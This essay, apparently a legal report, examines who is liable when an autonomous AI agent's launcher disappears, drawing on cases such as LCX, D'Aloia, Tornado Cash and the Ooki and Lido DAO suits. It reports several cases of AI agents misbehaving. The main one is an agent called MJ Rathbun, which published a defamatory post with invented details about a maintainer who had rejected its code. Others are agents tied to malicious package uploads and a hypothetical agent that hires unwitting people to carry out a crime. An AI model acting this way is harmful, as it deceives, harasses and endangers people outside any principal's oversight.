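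Most legal requests for user data name an account, but the victim of an anonymous agent may have only its posts. In 2025, US investigators obtained a warrant to identify a suspect from particular ChatGPT prompts. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre for internet law, asked whether OpenAI could search for a prompt if a warrant specified no account, and how far back it could search. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Owns This Agent?* that there is still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it. They propose that model companies use "canaries", distinctive traces that a company could look for in its own records.

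A canary would not help with the sample agent, because no model company handles its prompts. The owner of the rented machine may know only which wallet the rent comes from. An investigator's best leads would be the first payment into that wallet and whatever email address or phone number the person who launched the agent used to open its social media account.

### Suing someone without a name

A US claimant can sue "John Doe" and then ask the court for early disclosure. In federal court, neither side can normally demand evidence until both have met to plan the case, which is impossible if one of them is unknown. Judges can make an exception for good cause, and claimants often use this exception to ask an internet company who is behind an account. The claimant usually has 90 days to serve the lawsuit on the defendant, although a judge can allow longer.

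Judges sometimes refuse requests to unmask someone. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so a claimant who wants the name of an anonymous critic generally has to show first that the claim has some substance. Victims of theft can get a court to order identification more easily.

English courts allow claims against "persons unknown" if the claimant can describe them precisely enough. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court said that a claimant can sue unnamed squatters, who can be found at the property, but generally not a hit-and-run driver whom nobody can identify or contact. Someone who controls a particular wallet is more like the squatters, while the sample agent's launcher, who no longer has access to the wallet, is closer to the driver.

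An English claimant can apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a third party mixed up in the wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who the wrongdoer is. A Bankers Trust order requires a bank or exchange to disclose what happened to money that a fraudster took. Since October 2022, English courts have had a specific power to let claimants serve applications for this kind of information on companies abroad, though a foreign company may still ignore the order.

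### Delivering court papers to a wallet

A lawsuit cannot normally go ahead until the claimant has served the papers on the defendant. After a theft, LCX knew which wallet held some of its money but not who controlled the wallet. In June 2022 it obtained a temporary order from a New York judge. According to The Block, the order gave Centre Consortium, which could block wallets from using the stablecoin USDC, the legal authority to freeze the funds.

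LCX's lawyers then created a token containing a link to the court papers and sent it to the wallet, where it arrived on 6 June. By 15 June, 256 people had clicked the link, but this is weak evidence that the defendants saw the papers, because anyone can look up what a wallet holds. Much stronger evidence came the same day, when two lawyers filed notices that they were appearing for the unknown defendants.

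In *LCX AG v 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that a token sent to the defendants' wallet counted as proper service. The defendants had used the wallet as recently as 31 May, and it held nearly $1.3 million, so they were likely to return to it. The judge also ordered their law firm to name its clients within 48 hours, because lawyers' duty of confidentiality did not cover the clients' identities. The judge rejected the defendants' argument, which relied on a case about a blogger, that they had a right to stay anonymous online.

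It is unclear what LCX gained. The judge had not yet decided whether the court had jurisdiction over the defendants. Holland & Knight's *LCX AG vs. John Doe Nos. 1-25*, a list of court papers kept by LCX's lawyers, stops in July 2022, and no later judgment has been found. The ruling has at least been useful to other claimants, since a later New York decision published by FindLaw cites it in support of serving papers by NFT (a unique blockchain token).

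Fabrizio D'Aloia's case in England went further, but he lost. He alleged that fraudsters had tricked him into handing over about £2.5 million in stablecoins. In 2022 the High Court let him serve court papers on the unknown fraudsters by NFT and email (SCL, *High Court considers cryptocurrency status in English law*, 2024). According to Wyatt and Whitehouse's *D'Aloia* (2024), no earlier reported case had approved service by NFT.

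By the 2024 High Court trial of *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, D'Aloia had the name of a customer of Bitkub, a Thai exchange. The customer's account had received 400,000 USDT, a stablecoin, and D'Aloia argued that 46,291 of it was his. The money had apparently since left the account. The judge accepted that USDT is property and that a victim can trace it. He also found that Bitkub had repeatedly let the customer exceed its withdrawal limits despite suspicious activity. But the claim against Bitkub failed because D'Aloia's expert had not shown that any of his money reached the account.

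The judge noted that Tether, which issues USDT, seemed to have records that could have been used to follow the coins, but there was no evidence that anyone had tried. D'Aloia had also applied for judgment without a trial against the unknown fraudsters and two other exchanges. The trial did not deal with that application, and its outcome is unclear.

Service by token would work less well against the sample agent's launcher. The New York judge approved it because the defendants would probably return to the wallet for their money, but this launcher has no reason to look at the agent's wallet, so the token might reach only the agent. A claimant would do better to ask the court for permission to serve the launcher through an email address or social media account that the launcher still reads. Another US court similarly let the CFTC serve a DAO through the chat box on its website.

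### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The best-documented case of an agent with an unknown operator involved a hostile post, not theft. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. His article *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026. The project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. The agent responded by researching him and publishing an 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

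Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, also described the agent's account, the rejected change and the link to the attack. It was harder to establish whether the agent acted alone. According to activity data on The Shamblog, it worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have told it what to write. 404 Media called it an "alleged" AI agent and pointed out that humans had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

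Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and about six days after the attack someone did. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they had given it little supervision and had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. Afterwards, they said, they had told the agent only, "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they had left it running for those six days.

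The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which suggests that its author controlled the accounts. The operator's version of events is much harder to check. Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimated on The Shamblog a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human did everything. These figures are guesses, though Shambaugh is well informed. It is also unknown who wrote some of the more combative lines in the agent's personality file, such as "Don't stand down", because the agent could edit the file itself.

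The operator's name never became public, and no lawsuit seems to have followed. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. Nobody tried the legal routes, so Shambaugh's claim in an earlier post that such agents allow harassment with "zero traceability" seems too strong. A court could have ordered the code host GitHub, the server company and the model companies to disclose account details. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did, but one bill in the operator's real name would have been enough to identify them.

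A lawsuit might still have failed. Calling somebody insecure is probably an opinion, which US defamation law protects, so Shambaugh would have had to rely on the invented details. Much of the evidence may also be gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which could have held the best record of who told the agent to do what.

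The deletion also shows that the operator could shut down the agent, which they did after Shambaugh asked. He had warned that no central actor could shut down agents of this type, which run on free software on people's own computers. During those six days, the operator could not be held accountable but could still have stopped the agent.

### Known, but abroad

Some launchers will be hard to bring to court even though they are easy to identify. A claimant who has the launcher's address can use established ways to serve papers in another country, including the Hague Service Convention, which does not apply when the address is unknown. If the launcher ignores the lawsuit, a court with jurisdiction can give judgment without them. Collecting the money then depends on finding assets in a country that will enforce the judgment. A criminal prosecution usually depends on extradition, and many countries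 refuse to extradite their own citizens.

Even so, a claimant is better off with a known defendant abroad than with an unknown one, because a known person may travel or move money to a more cooperative country. An extradition treaty is useful only once the person has been identified, and better tracing can't help if a foreign government then refuses to hand them over.

### When is anonymity only a delay?

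Between 5 and 12 May 2026, unknown actors uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and RubyGems had to stop new sign-ups for four days. A security company reported the campaign on 13 May without linking it to AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* that three outside researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents on 11 September, about four months after it began. Some packages had "oai" in their filenames, and the methods matched those of an earlier incident OpenAI had already acknowledged. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but called their tasks benign, and said it had been unable to verify the specific claims about malicious packages.

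The researchers needed only the packages and something to compare them with, not a court order. Their target was also a large company, with extensive records and a reason to answer questions. A person who launches an agent alone might leave fewer clues and could keep quiet.

Hu and Rong distinguish pseudonymous agents, whose wallets might lead to a person, from anonymous ones with no traceable person behind them. Investigators often can't tell which kind they have until they have followed every trail. The person behind an agent can still be identified if a company still has a record linking the agent to them, and if someone with the legal power to demand that record does so before the company deletes it. The person will probably never be identified if every trail ends at an account with no real name behind it, or if the only useful records no longer exist.

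Companies delete their logs, so a victim who waits a year may lose the best evidence. But blockchain payments stay public, and a launcher could be identified years later by cashing out through an exchange. The sample agent's launcher, for example, may have kept some of the token in another wallet, and selling it could give investigators a new lead.

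## Is someone who launches an agent and walks away still liable?

Someone who launches an agent and walks away can still be liable for what they did before leaving, including building the agent, choosing its goal and giving up the power to stop it. Leaving helps them in one respect, because courts rarely blame people for failing to do what they no longer could. Liability also depends on the kind of harm. Someone the agent injured would have several possible claims, while the sample agent's token holders, who lost only money, would mostly have to prove fraud.

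### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The details vary by country, even within the EU, where the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

It is easiest to argue that the launch itself was careless. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A defendant is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or **B < P × L**. Suppose the launcher could have kept a working off switch for $5,000, and there was a 5% chance that the agent would cause $1 million of injuries that the switch would have prevented. The expected loss is $50,000, ten times the cost of the switch, so leaving it out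 was careless.

The launcher might argue that an off switch would have defeated the project's purpose. Lost benefits count as part of the burden of a precaution, but a court is unlikely to put a high value on making an agent impossible to stop. A court could also treat voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's framework for agents, as evidence of what careful people do.

Failing to monitor or recall the agent is a separate ground for liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if they did nothing wrong at first. A launcher who still has the password and learns that the agent is giving people dangerous medical advice therefore has to act. A launcher without access can do much less, but may be the only person who knows which machine the agent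 runs on. Reasonable care could then mean telling the machine's owner.

Negligence would be a weak claim for the token holders, because US and English courts generally do not award compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. There are exceptions, such as bad advice from someone who took responsibility for it. The token holders would do better to allege fraud, but they would then have to show that the launcher knew the agent's claims would be false or did not care whether they were true.

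### Did something later break the chain?

A launcher may argue that somebody or something else caused the harm. Another person's act can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the possibility of that act is what made the defendant's conduct risky. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a case in which young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards were in bed, then damaged a yacht. The boys had acted deliberately, but the court held that the government could still be liable, because the guards were there to prevent this.

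By the same reasoning, the trolls who taught Spore.fun's agent to repeat their insults would not relieve its developers of responsibility, because anyone who connects a learning agent to social media should expect people to do this. But if a stranger who knew what one of Hu and Fangting's bankrupt agents did paid to restart it ten years later, a court could well treat that payment as a new cause of any harm that followed.

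The agent's own decisions are less likely to break the chain of causation, because the law does not treat an AI as a person whose free choice could replace the launcher's. Proof is a bigger problem. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that changes its strategies and produces offspring may change so much from its original design that nobody can trace a harmful act to a particular author. But a defendant usually only needs to have foreseen the type of harm, not how it would happen. Someone who tells an agent to maximise revenue can foresee dishonest selling without knowing which lies it will tell.

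Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The sample agent's launcher therefore could not tell a California court that the agent alone was to blame because it had decided to lie. They could still argue that nobody could have predicted the lies, though that argument relies on many of the same facts. AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable, since the claimant still has to prove fraud, negligence or some other wrong.

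### The EU's new product liability rules

A product liability claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not necessarily that anyone was careless. Whether software counts as a product has long been disputed in the United States. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

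The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. Someone who launches an agent like the sample agent could qualify if they put it into service in the EU as a commercial activity, and promoting a token probably counts as one. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still applies to products that reached the market earlier.

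A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. The new directive limits this defence for software within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if they make or approve changes to the product, or can supply updates. Someone who can still update an agent may therefore be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

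Taken alone, this rule gives a launcher a reason to destroy their keys, since a person who cannot update the agent is not liable for missing updates. The directive's preamble partly closes this loophole by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A claimant could also argue that an agent nobody can correct was defective from the start.

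A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. An agent that rewrites itself is not a person, so it cannot take over its launcher's liability in this way. According to the preamble, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. The new rules might therefore cover some agents launched before December 2026.

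The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an agent's code is exempt even if a company later builds the code into a paid product. The company is then liable if the code is defective. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the software or by collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

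The directive does not help the 3,000 token holders, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Someone who poisoned themselves by following the agent's health advice might have a claim. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, although a substantial modification restarts the period. The sample agent could run for 18 years on its savings, so it could still be running after its launcher's liability ends.

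### Escaped animals, wrecks and satellites

Hu and Fangting compare abandoned agents to feral animals, and write that the owner is responsible for harm done by an owned animal but nobody is responsible for harm done by a feral one. The law is often stricter on owners than this. Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. In the United States, the owner of an escaped lion is traditionally liable for harm it does even without proof that the owner was careless, but strict liability for a native wild animal ends once the animal has returned to its natural state.

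A newly abandoned agent is more like the lion, because its launcher introduced a new danger. The comparison weakens as the agent changes and copies itself. Hu and Fangting note that feral populations develop in new directions rather than reverting to their wild ancestors' form, and a farmer whose pigs escaped decades ago would hardly be liable for damage by their descendants today. They also argue that the state can kill a dangerous animal but cannot eradicate software on an unchangeable blockchain. That is true of a smart contract but not of an AI agent, because the agent's model runs on somebody's machine.

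The Nairobi Wreck Removal Convention of 2007 requires a ship's registered owner to mark and remove a hazardous wreck, and requires larger ships to carry insurance for the cost. If the owner does nothing, the coastal state can remove the wreck and claim the cost directly from the insurer. The owner can't escape this duty by abandoning the ship, because it falls on whoever was registered when the accident happened. This works because ships have registries and ports can check their insurance certificates, whereas an agent can start running without being registered or insured.

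Space law goes furthest in separating liability from control. A country that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes on Earth, even if the country was not at fault and however long ago the launch was. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 went out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. But these rules apply to countries, which cannot launch anonymously and disappear as a person deploying an agent might. A rocket is also much easier to notice than a program on a rented computer.

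### The Morris worm

Criminal liability usually depends on what defendants intended or knew, as well as what they did. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, or self-copying program, onto the early internet. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. To prevent administrators from blocking the worm with a false "yes", Morris made it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and computers across the country crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

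Morris argued that he had not meant to cause any damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction under the federal computer fraud law. He had meant to access the computers without authorisation, and the law then required no other intent. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The case shows that losing control is no defence for someone who intended the unlawful act. It would apply well to a launcher who told an agent to break into computers and then could not call it back. It is much less useful against one who gave the agent a lawful goal and learned later that it had hacked computers to achieve it. Congress has also rewritten the offence since 1991, setting different penalties for intentional and reckless damage.

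### Alexey Pertsev

The Tornado Cash prosecutions come closer to the problem of software that nobody can switch off. Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov created this mixer, which accepts cryptocurrency from one address and lets the user withdraw it at another. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. According to the Dutch courts' summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, investigators had linked $1.2 billion of the ether that passed through the service to 36 thefts.

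Pertsev said that users were responsible for not abusing Tornado Cash, and that its design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court held him responsible for that design, reasoning that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, he should have built it in. The judgment called the code's unchangeable properties "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers", as quoted in heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*. A DAO later took over governance, but this did not help Pertsev's defence because the DAO's decisions affected only future versions. The founders had also kept enough votes to control the DAO.

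The court relied on both what Pertsev knew and what he built. He had taken part in chat groups that discussed the thefts and the arrival of stolen money, and he kept developing the service until his arrest in August 2022. The court said he accepted the risk of evident and foreseeable use by criminals, and Dutch law treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent.

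The ruling is not final. Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for crypto developers, reports in *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, its account of a 2026 panel, that the appeal had no hearing date and that the panel's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

At that panel Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, compared him to a car manufacturer, which nobody prosecutes when robbers escape in one of its cars. But Pertsev knew about particular thefts and discussed them while he continued to improve Tornado Cash, which a manufacturer does not usually do. De Boer's stronger objection is that Tornado Cash's contracts are still in use and nobody can change them. She asked whether a developer should be responsible "in eternity" for what other people do with the code.

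Liability depends partly on when the developer must have known about the crime. Hertoghs advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), a commentary by Dutch lawyers, asks how specific Pertsev's knowledge had to be and how it related to his particular acts. If guilt requires knowledge at the time of the act, a developer who left before any thief used the service would be much harder to convict than Pertsev was.

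### Roman Storm

US prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm argued that a tool with lawful and unlawful uses, like an encrypted messaging app or a hammer, is not criminal in itself, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). He also pointed to the developers' efforts to block users in certain places. After almost a week of deliberation in August 2025, the jury convicted him of the licensing conspiracy and could not agree on the other two charges.

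Storm's conviction carries up to five years in prison. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, emphasises that the founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. According to prosecutors, Storm kept transmitting stolen money even after the FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers for the theft. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a retrial on the two undecided charges. The outcome of both requests is unclear.

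The US Justice Department has become more lenient towards developers. DL News reports that the department said in April 2025 it would stop charging mixers over their users' acts or unwitting breaches of regulations, except when owners know they are handling dirty money. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, who then led the department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), he also limited new charges for transmitting criminal money through decentralised services, partly because developers had relied on the Treasury's guidance about software that never holds its users' funds.

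Developers have good reason not to rely too heavily on this policy. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argues that prosecutors would still have charged Storm under it. Peter van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a crypto advocacy group, objected in remarks quoted by The Rage that the policy only guides prosecutors' discretion. It does not bind courts, and a later administration could reverse it.

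Neither prosecution really tests whether someone who walks away is liable, because both men were still working on Tornado Cash while they knew that thieves were using it. Storm was convicted of helping to run a business, which someone who has left is no longer doing. The Dutch ruling is a greater threat to someone who leaves, because the court treated the lack of any control as Pertsev's own choice. By that reasoning, someone who makes an agent impossible to stop, while accepting a considerable chance that it will launder money, could be guilty of laundering that happens after they leave.

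The chance of a crime would be harder to prove for an AI agent than for Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash did the same thing for every user, so its developers knew exactly how it would treat a thief's deposit. An agent chooses its own methods, so its launcher can more plausibly claim not to have expected it to commit a crime.

### Agents that hire unwitting people

Krook (2026) describes a case in which there may be no guilty person. As Hu and Fangting summarise the argument, an agent plans a crime and hires people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of it. One might collect a parcel and another rent a locker. None of them knows the whole plan, so they lack the knowledge required for guilt, while the agent cannot have criminal intent because it is not a legal person. Qu and colleagues mention an existing platform, RentaHuman, where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical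 world.

Criminal law has long held that someone who gets an innocent person to deliver poison is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. If the launcher told the agent to commit the crime, a court could apply the same principle and treat both the agent and the workers as the launcher's instruments. But if the launcher only told the agent to make money, there may be no guilty person behind the crime, and Krook's argument is right about that case.

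The gap is narrower than it may look, though. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty despite not knowing for certain. Some offences do not require intent. In England, a launcher whose gross carelessness created an obvious risk of death could be charged with manslaughter if somebody died. There is no equally general offence for carelessly causing people to lose money, so the gap is widest for financial losses like those the sample agent causes.

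### Four launchers

The table gives the most likely answers for four launchers under the US and European rules described above. In the first three cases, the agent has injured somebody, and launching it without an off switch was careless.

| | Liable to the victim? | Guilty of the agent's crimes? | Would a judgment stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the profits** | Yes | Yes, if they know about the crimes and continue to help | Possibly, if they still control its money |
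| **Destroys the keys on purpose** | Yes, for the launch and for giving up control | Only if they intended the crimes or accepted the risk beforehand | No |
| **Dies** | The estate is, for a limited time | No | No, unless an heir has a working key |
| **Only published the code** | Usually not | No, unless they meant to help a crime | No |

A launcher who keeps the agent's profits is in the weakest legal position. Each payment is a reason to find out what the agent is doing, and a launcher who keeps supporting the agent after learning of a fraud will find it much harder to deny intent. A court may also order the launcher to hand over the profits.

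A launcher might destroy an agent's keys for a good reason, such as preventing a theft like the one from AIXBT. But the launcher could do that by destroying only the key that spends the money and keeping a separate switch that can only turn the agent off. Destroying both is therefore hard to justify. The launcher would be liable for that decision, though not for failing to use a switch that no longer exists.

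The launcher's death ends any prosecution, but not necessarily a claim for damages. In California, a claim can proceed against the estate even if the loss happened after the death. However, the claimant usually has to sue within a year of the death, and this deadline applies even to harm that happens later, so someone the agent injures two years after the death would probably have no claim against the estate. The launcher's relatives are not liable simply because they are heirs, but one who finds a working key and leaves a dangerous agent running could be liable for their own carelessness.

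Someone who only published the code should normally not be liable, because they did not choose the agent's goal, fund its wallet or start it running. The EU directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, and its preamble treats bare source code as information, not a product. That could change if the publisher advertised the code to criminals, or kept running a service that every copy depends on. A free package that launches a sealed agent with one click, using instructions the publisher wrote, would be a harder case, because the person who clicks is still the launcher but the publisher has made most of the decisions.

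### Should liability outlast control?

The main argument for lasting liability is that launchers would otherwise have a financial incentive to walk away. Suppose a launcher expects an agent to cause $50,000 of harm. If liability ended when control did, the launcher could avoid paying for any of it by destroying a key, and the agent would be more dangerous afterwards. Qu and colleagues accordingly favour residual liability for people who materially enable or benefit from an agent's deployment, especially if they left out required safeguards.

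Critics' objection that it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control is a good argument against punishing a launcher for failing to stop the agent, but a weak one against holding them responsible for making it unstoppable. Courts convict drivers who fall asleep at the wheel, even though they cannot control the car while asleep, because they chose to keep driving when they were tired. The objection gets stronger with time, because a launcher can foresee much about an agent's first year but very little about its fifteenth, by which point strangers and the agent itself may have changed almost everything about it. This is a reason to put a time limit on liability, as the EU directive does, and to require more proof for a criminal conviction than for damages.

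Another worry is that lasting liability would discourage open-source work. On the panel about Pertsev's case, André Omietanski of Aztec Labs, which builds privacy software, warned that legal uncertainty would push developers out of the EU, according to DeFi Education Fund. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer whom Kazakhstan has pursued, said that activists depend on privacy tools. These concerns are serious, but a rule could apply only to people who start an agent, fund it or profit from it, and not to open-source developers who only publish code.

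Liability may also fail to deter the people most likely to launch such agents. Qu and colleagues argue that people with ideological or malicious motives may ignore the legal risk, particularly if launching an agent is cheap and they can do it anonymously. That is probably true of those people, but companies with assets and a reputation would still have a reason to keep an off switch. A launcher who ignored the risk might also have money to compensate the victims, even if the judgment didn't stop the agent.

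## Can token holders and voters be held responsible for an agent?

People who vote on an agent's rules or share its income may have to pay for harm it does, even if its launcher has vanished. US judges have let lawsuits go ahead on the theory that token holders who run a business together are partners, each of whom can be liable for all of its debts. But no judge in the leading cases has yet decided, after hearing evidence, that a token holder is a partner. Someone who only owns a tradable token is unlikely to be liable, and that probably describes all 3,000 holders of the sample agent's token.

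A launcher can give up control of an agent and leave it to token holders. The program in the enclave could read token vote results from a blockchain and follow them, so that token holders could change the agent's instructions or switch it off when the launcher could not. Something like this has already happened at Spore.fun, where holders of a parent agent's token voted on its successors' characteristics. Other people may put money into an agent without getting a say in return. For example, Marc Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal did not make him a partner.

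### Partnership without registration

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they intended to be. They don't have to register or sign anything, because their conduct can imply an agreement. England's Partnership Act 1890 uses a similar test.

Courts give the most weight to whether the supposed partners had a right to help manage the business. They also consider whether those people shared profits and losses, and whether they contributed money, property or work. California presumes that anyone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, but other evidence can rebut that presumption.

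Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a claimant wins $900,000 against a partnership of 30 people, the claimant can collect all of it from the one partner who has money, and that partner must then try to recover $30,000 from each of the others. A claimant in California must usually try to collect from the partnership's assets first. A judge can waive this step if it would be too burdensome, as it might be if nobody could access the key to the wallet holding the assets. New partners are generally not personally liable for debts from before they joined.

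### Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran the bZx Protocol, software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it pause trading, change the code and move users' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, they wouldn't be able to do anything, because "we've given it all to the community".

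In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. It served the DAO through the help chat box on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge, William Orrick, later had the CFTC also serve Bean and Kistner, as token holders it could identify. He then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people joined together for a common purpose, and that the CFTC had served it properly.

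In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment because nobody appeared for the DAO. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. The order also applied to any US web host or domain registrar that learned of it, so the site could be removed without the DAO's help.

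This is a weaker precedent than the CFTC (2023) suggested by calling it a "sweeping victory". Four outside groups argued about the DAO's legal status, but no defendant contested the facts, so Orrick took the CFTC's allegations as true and declined to adopt the agency's proposed findings. The judgment is final, but it is against the DAO and does not order any token holder to pay.

*Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a 2024 proposal on another DAO's forum, reports that the order led to takedowns of Ooki's web infrastructure. However, web hosts cannot delete smart contracts from a blockchain, so people who knew how to use the contracts directly would not have needed the website. Orrick had found that the token holders controlled the administrator keys, which could have paused trading. It is unclear whether they ever used the keys to do so, or whether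 anyone paid the penalty.

### Sarcuni v. bZx DAO

In November 2021, before the DAO changed its name, one of its developers opened a Word document containing malicious software. A hacker obtained the developer's private key and stole about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims alleged that it would take thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence.

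In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California accepted that everyone holding the DAO's token could plausibly be a partner. The defendants argued that the holders' voting rights were too limited, but the judge said that partners need not control the whole business. The holders could also vote to pay themselves from the DAO's treasury, which supported the claim that they shared profits. The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. The judge disagreed, noting that the people behind the DAO had chosen not to register a company with limited liability, and quoted Kistner's remarks on the call.

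He also allowed a negligence claim even though the users' loss was purely financial. The users had a special relationship with the DAO because they had entrusted money to its software, hackers had attacked it before, and its creators had told users not to worry about theft. Customers who gave an agent their money to invest could make a similar argument.

The judge dismissed the claims against Bean and two companies but let the lawsuit continue against Kistner and two investment firms. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he assumed the users' allegations were true. The later outcome is unclear.

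### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Lido pools customers' ether, stakes it to earn rewards, and keeps 5% of them. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. Lido's founders are about as hard to reach as the launcher of an ownerless agent. According to the complaint, one lives in Cyprus, another on a remote Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, and the third's location seems to be unknown.

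The court let Samuels serve the DAO through public posts, including *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO* on the DAO's forum. If the token holders ignored the lawsuit, they risked a default judgment like the one against Ooki, but organising a defence might suggest that they were an organisation. In July 2024 holders of 51.2 million LDO, about 5% of the billion tokens originally created, voted to pay a company called Dolphin to seek dismissal. The proposal offered up to 200,000 DAI, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar, and denied that Lido was any kind of legal entity.

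In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Dolphin argued that Lido was only autonomous software and that its votes were just polls. Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, rejected this argument. He noted that Lido allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and called its conduct "the actions of an entity run by people". Dolphin's argument would be more plausible for an agent that did its own hiring and spending.

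Samuels had a narrower theory of partnership than the bZx users. He claimed that the partners were those who could take a meaningful part in running Lido, not everyone with a token. Chhabria found it plausible that three of the four firms were partners. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it had used its tokens to vote for selling itself more tokens. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had done or said anything about governance. The defendants also argued that Samuels was himself a partner because he had bought the token, but Chhabria saw no sign that he had helped run the business.

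Like the bZx ruling, this one only let the case continue. Chhabria said the evidence might show a smaller partnership, such as the founders alone, or a larger one that included every holder. In January 2025, a law firm asked to help lead the case for the investors, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. No later ruling or settlement has been found.

### The sample agent's 3,000 holders

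The sample agent's token gives its holders no votes or income. They do not run a business together, so even the broad theory in the bZx case would not make them partners. The agent's false claims also harmed many of them. If buying the token made someone a partner, each victim could owe money to the others.

The answer could be different if the launcher had designed the token so that some tokens carried votes on the agent's instructions and some paid a share of the fees it collected. The table applies only if the agent's program follows the votes.

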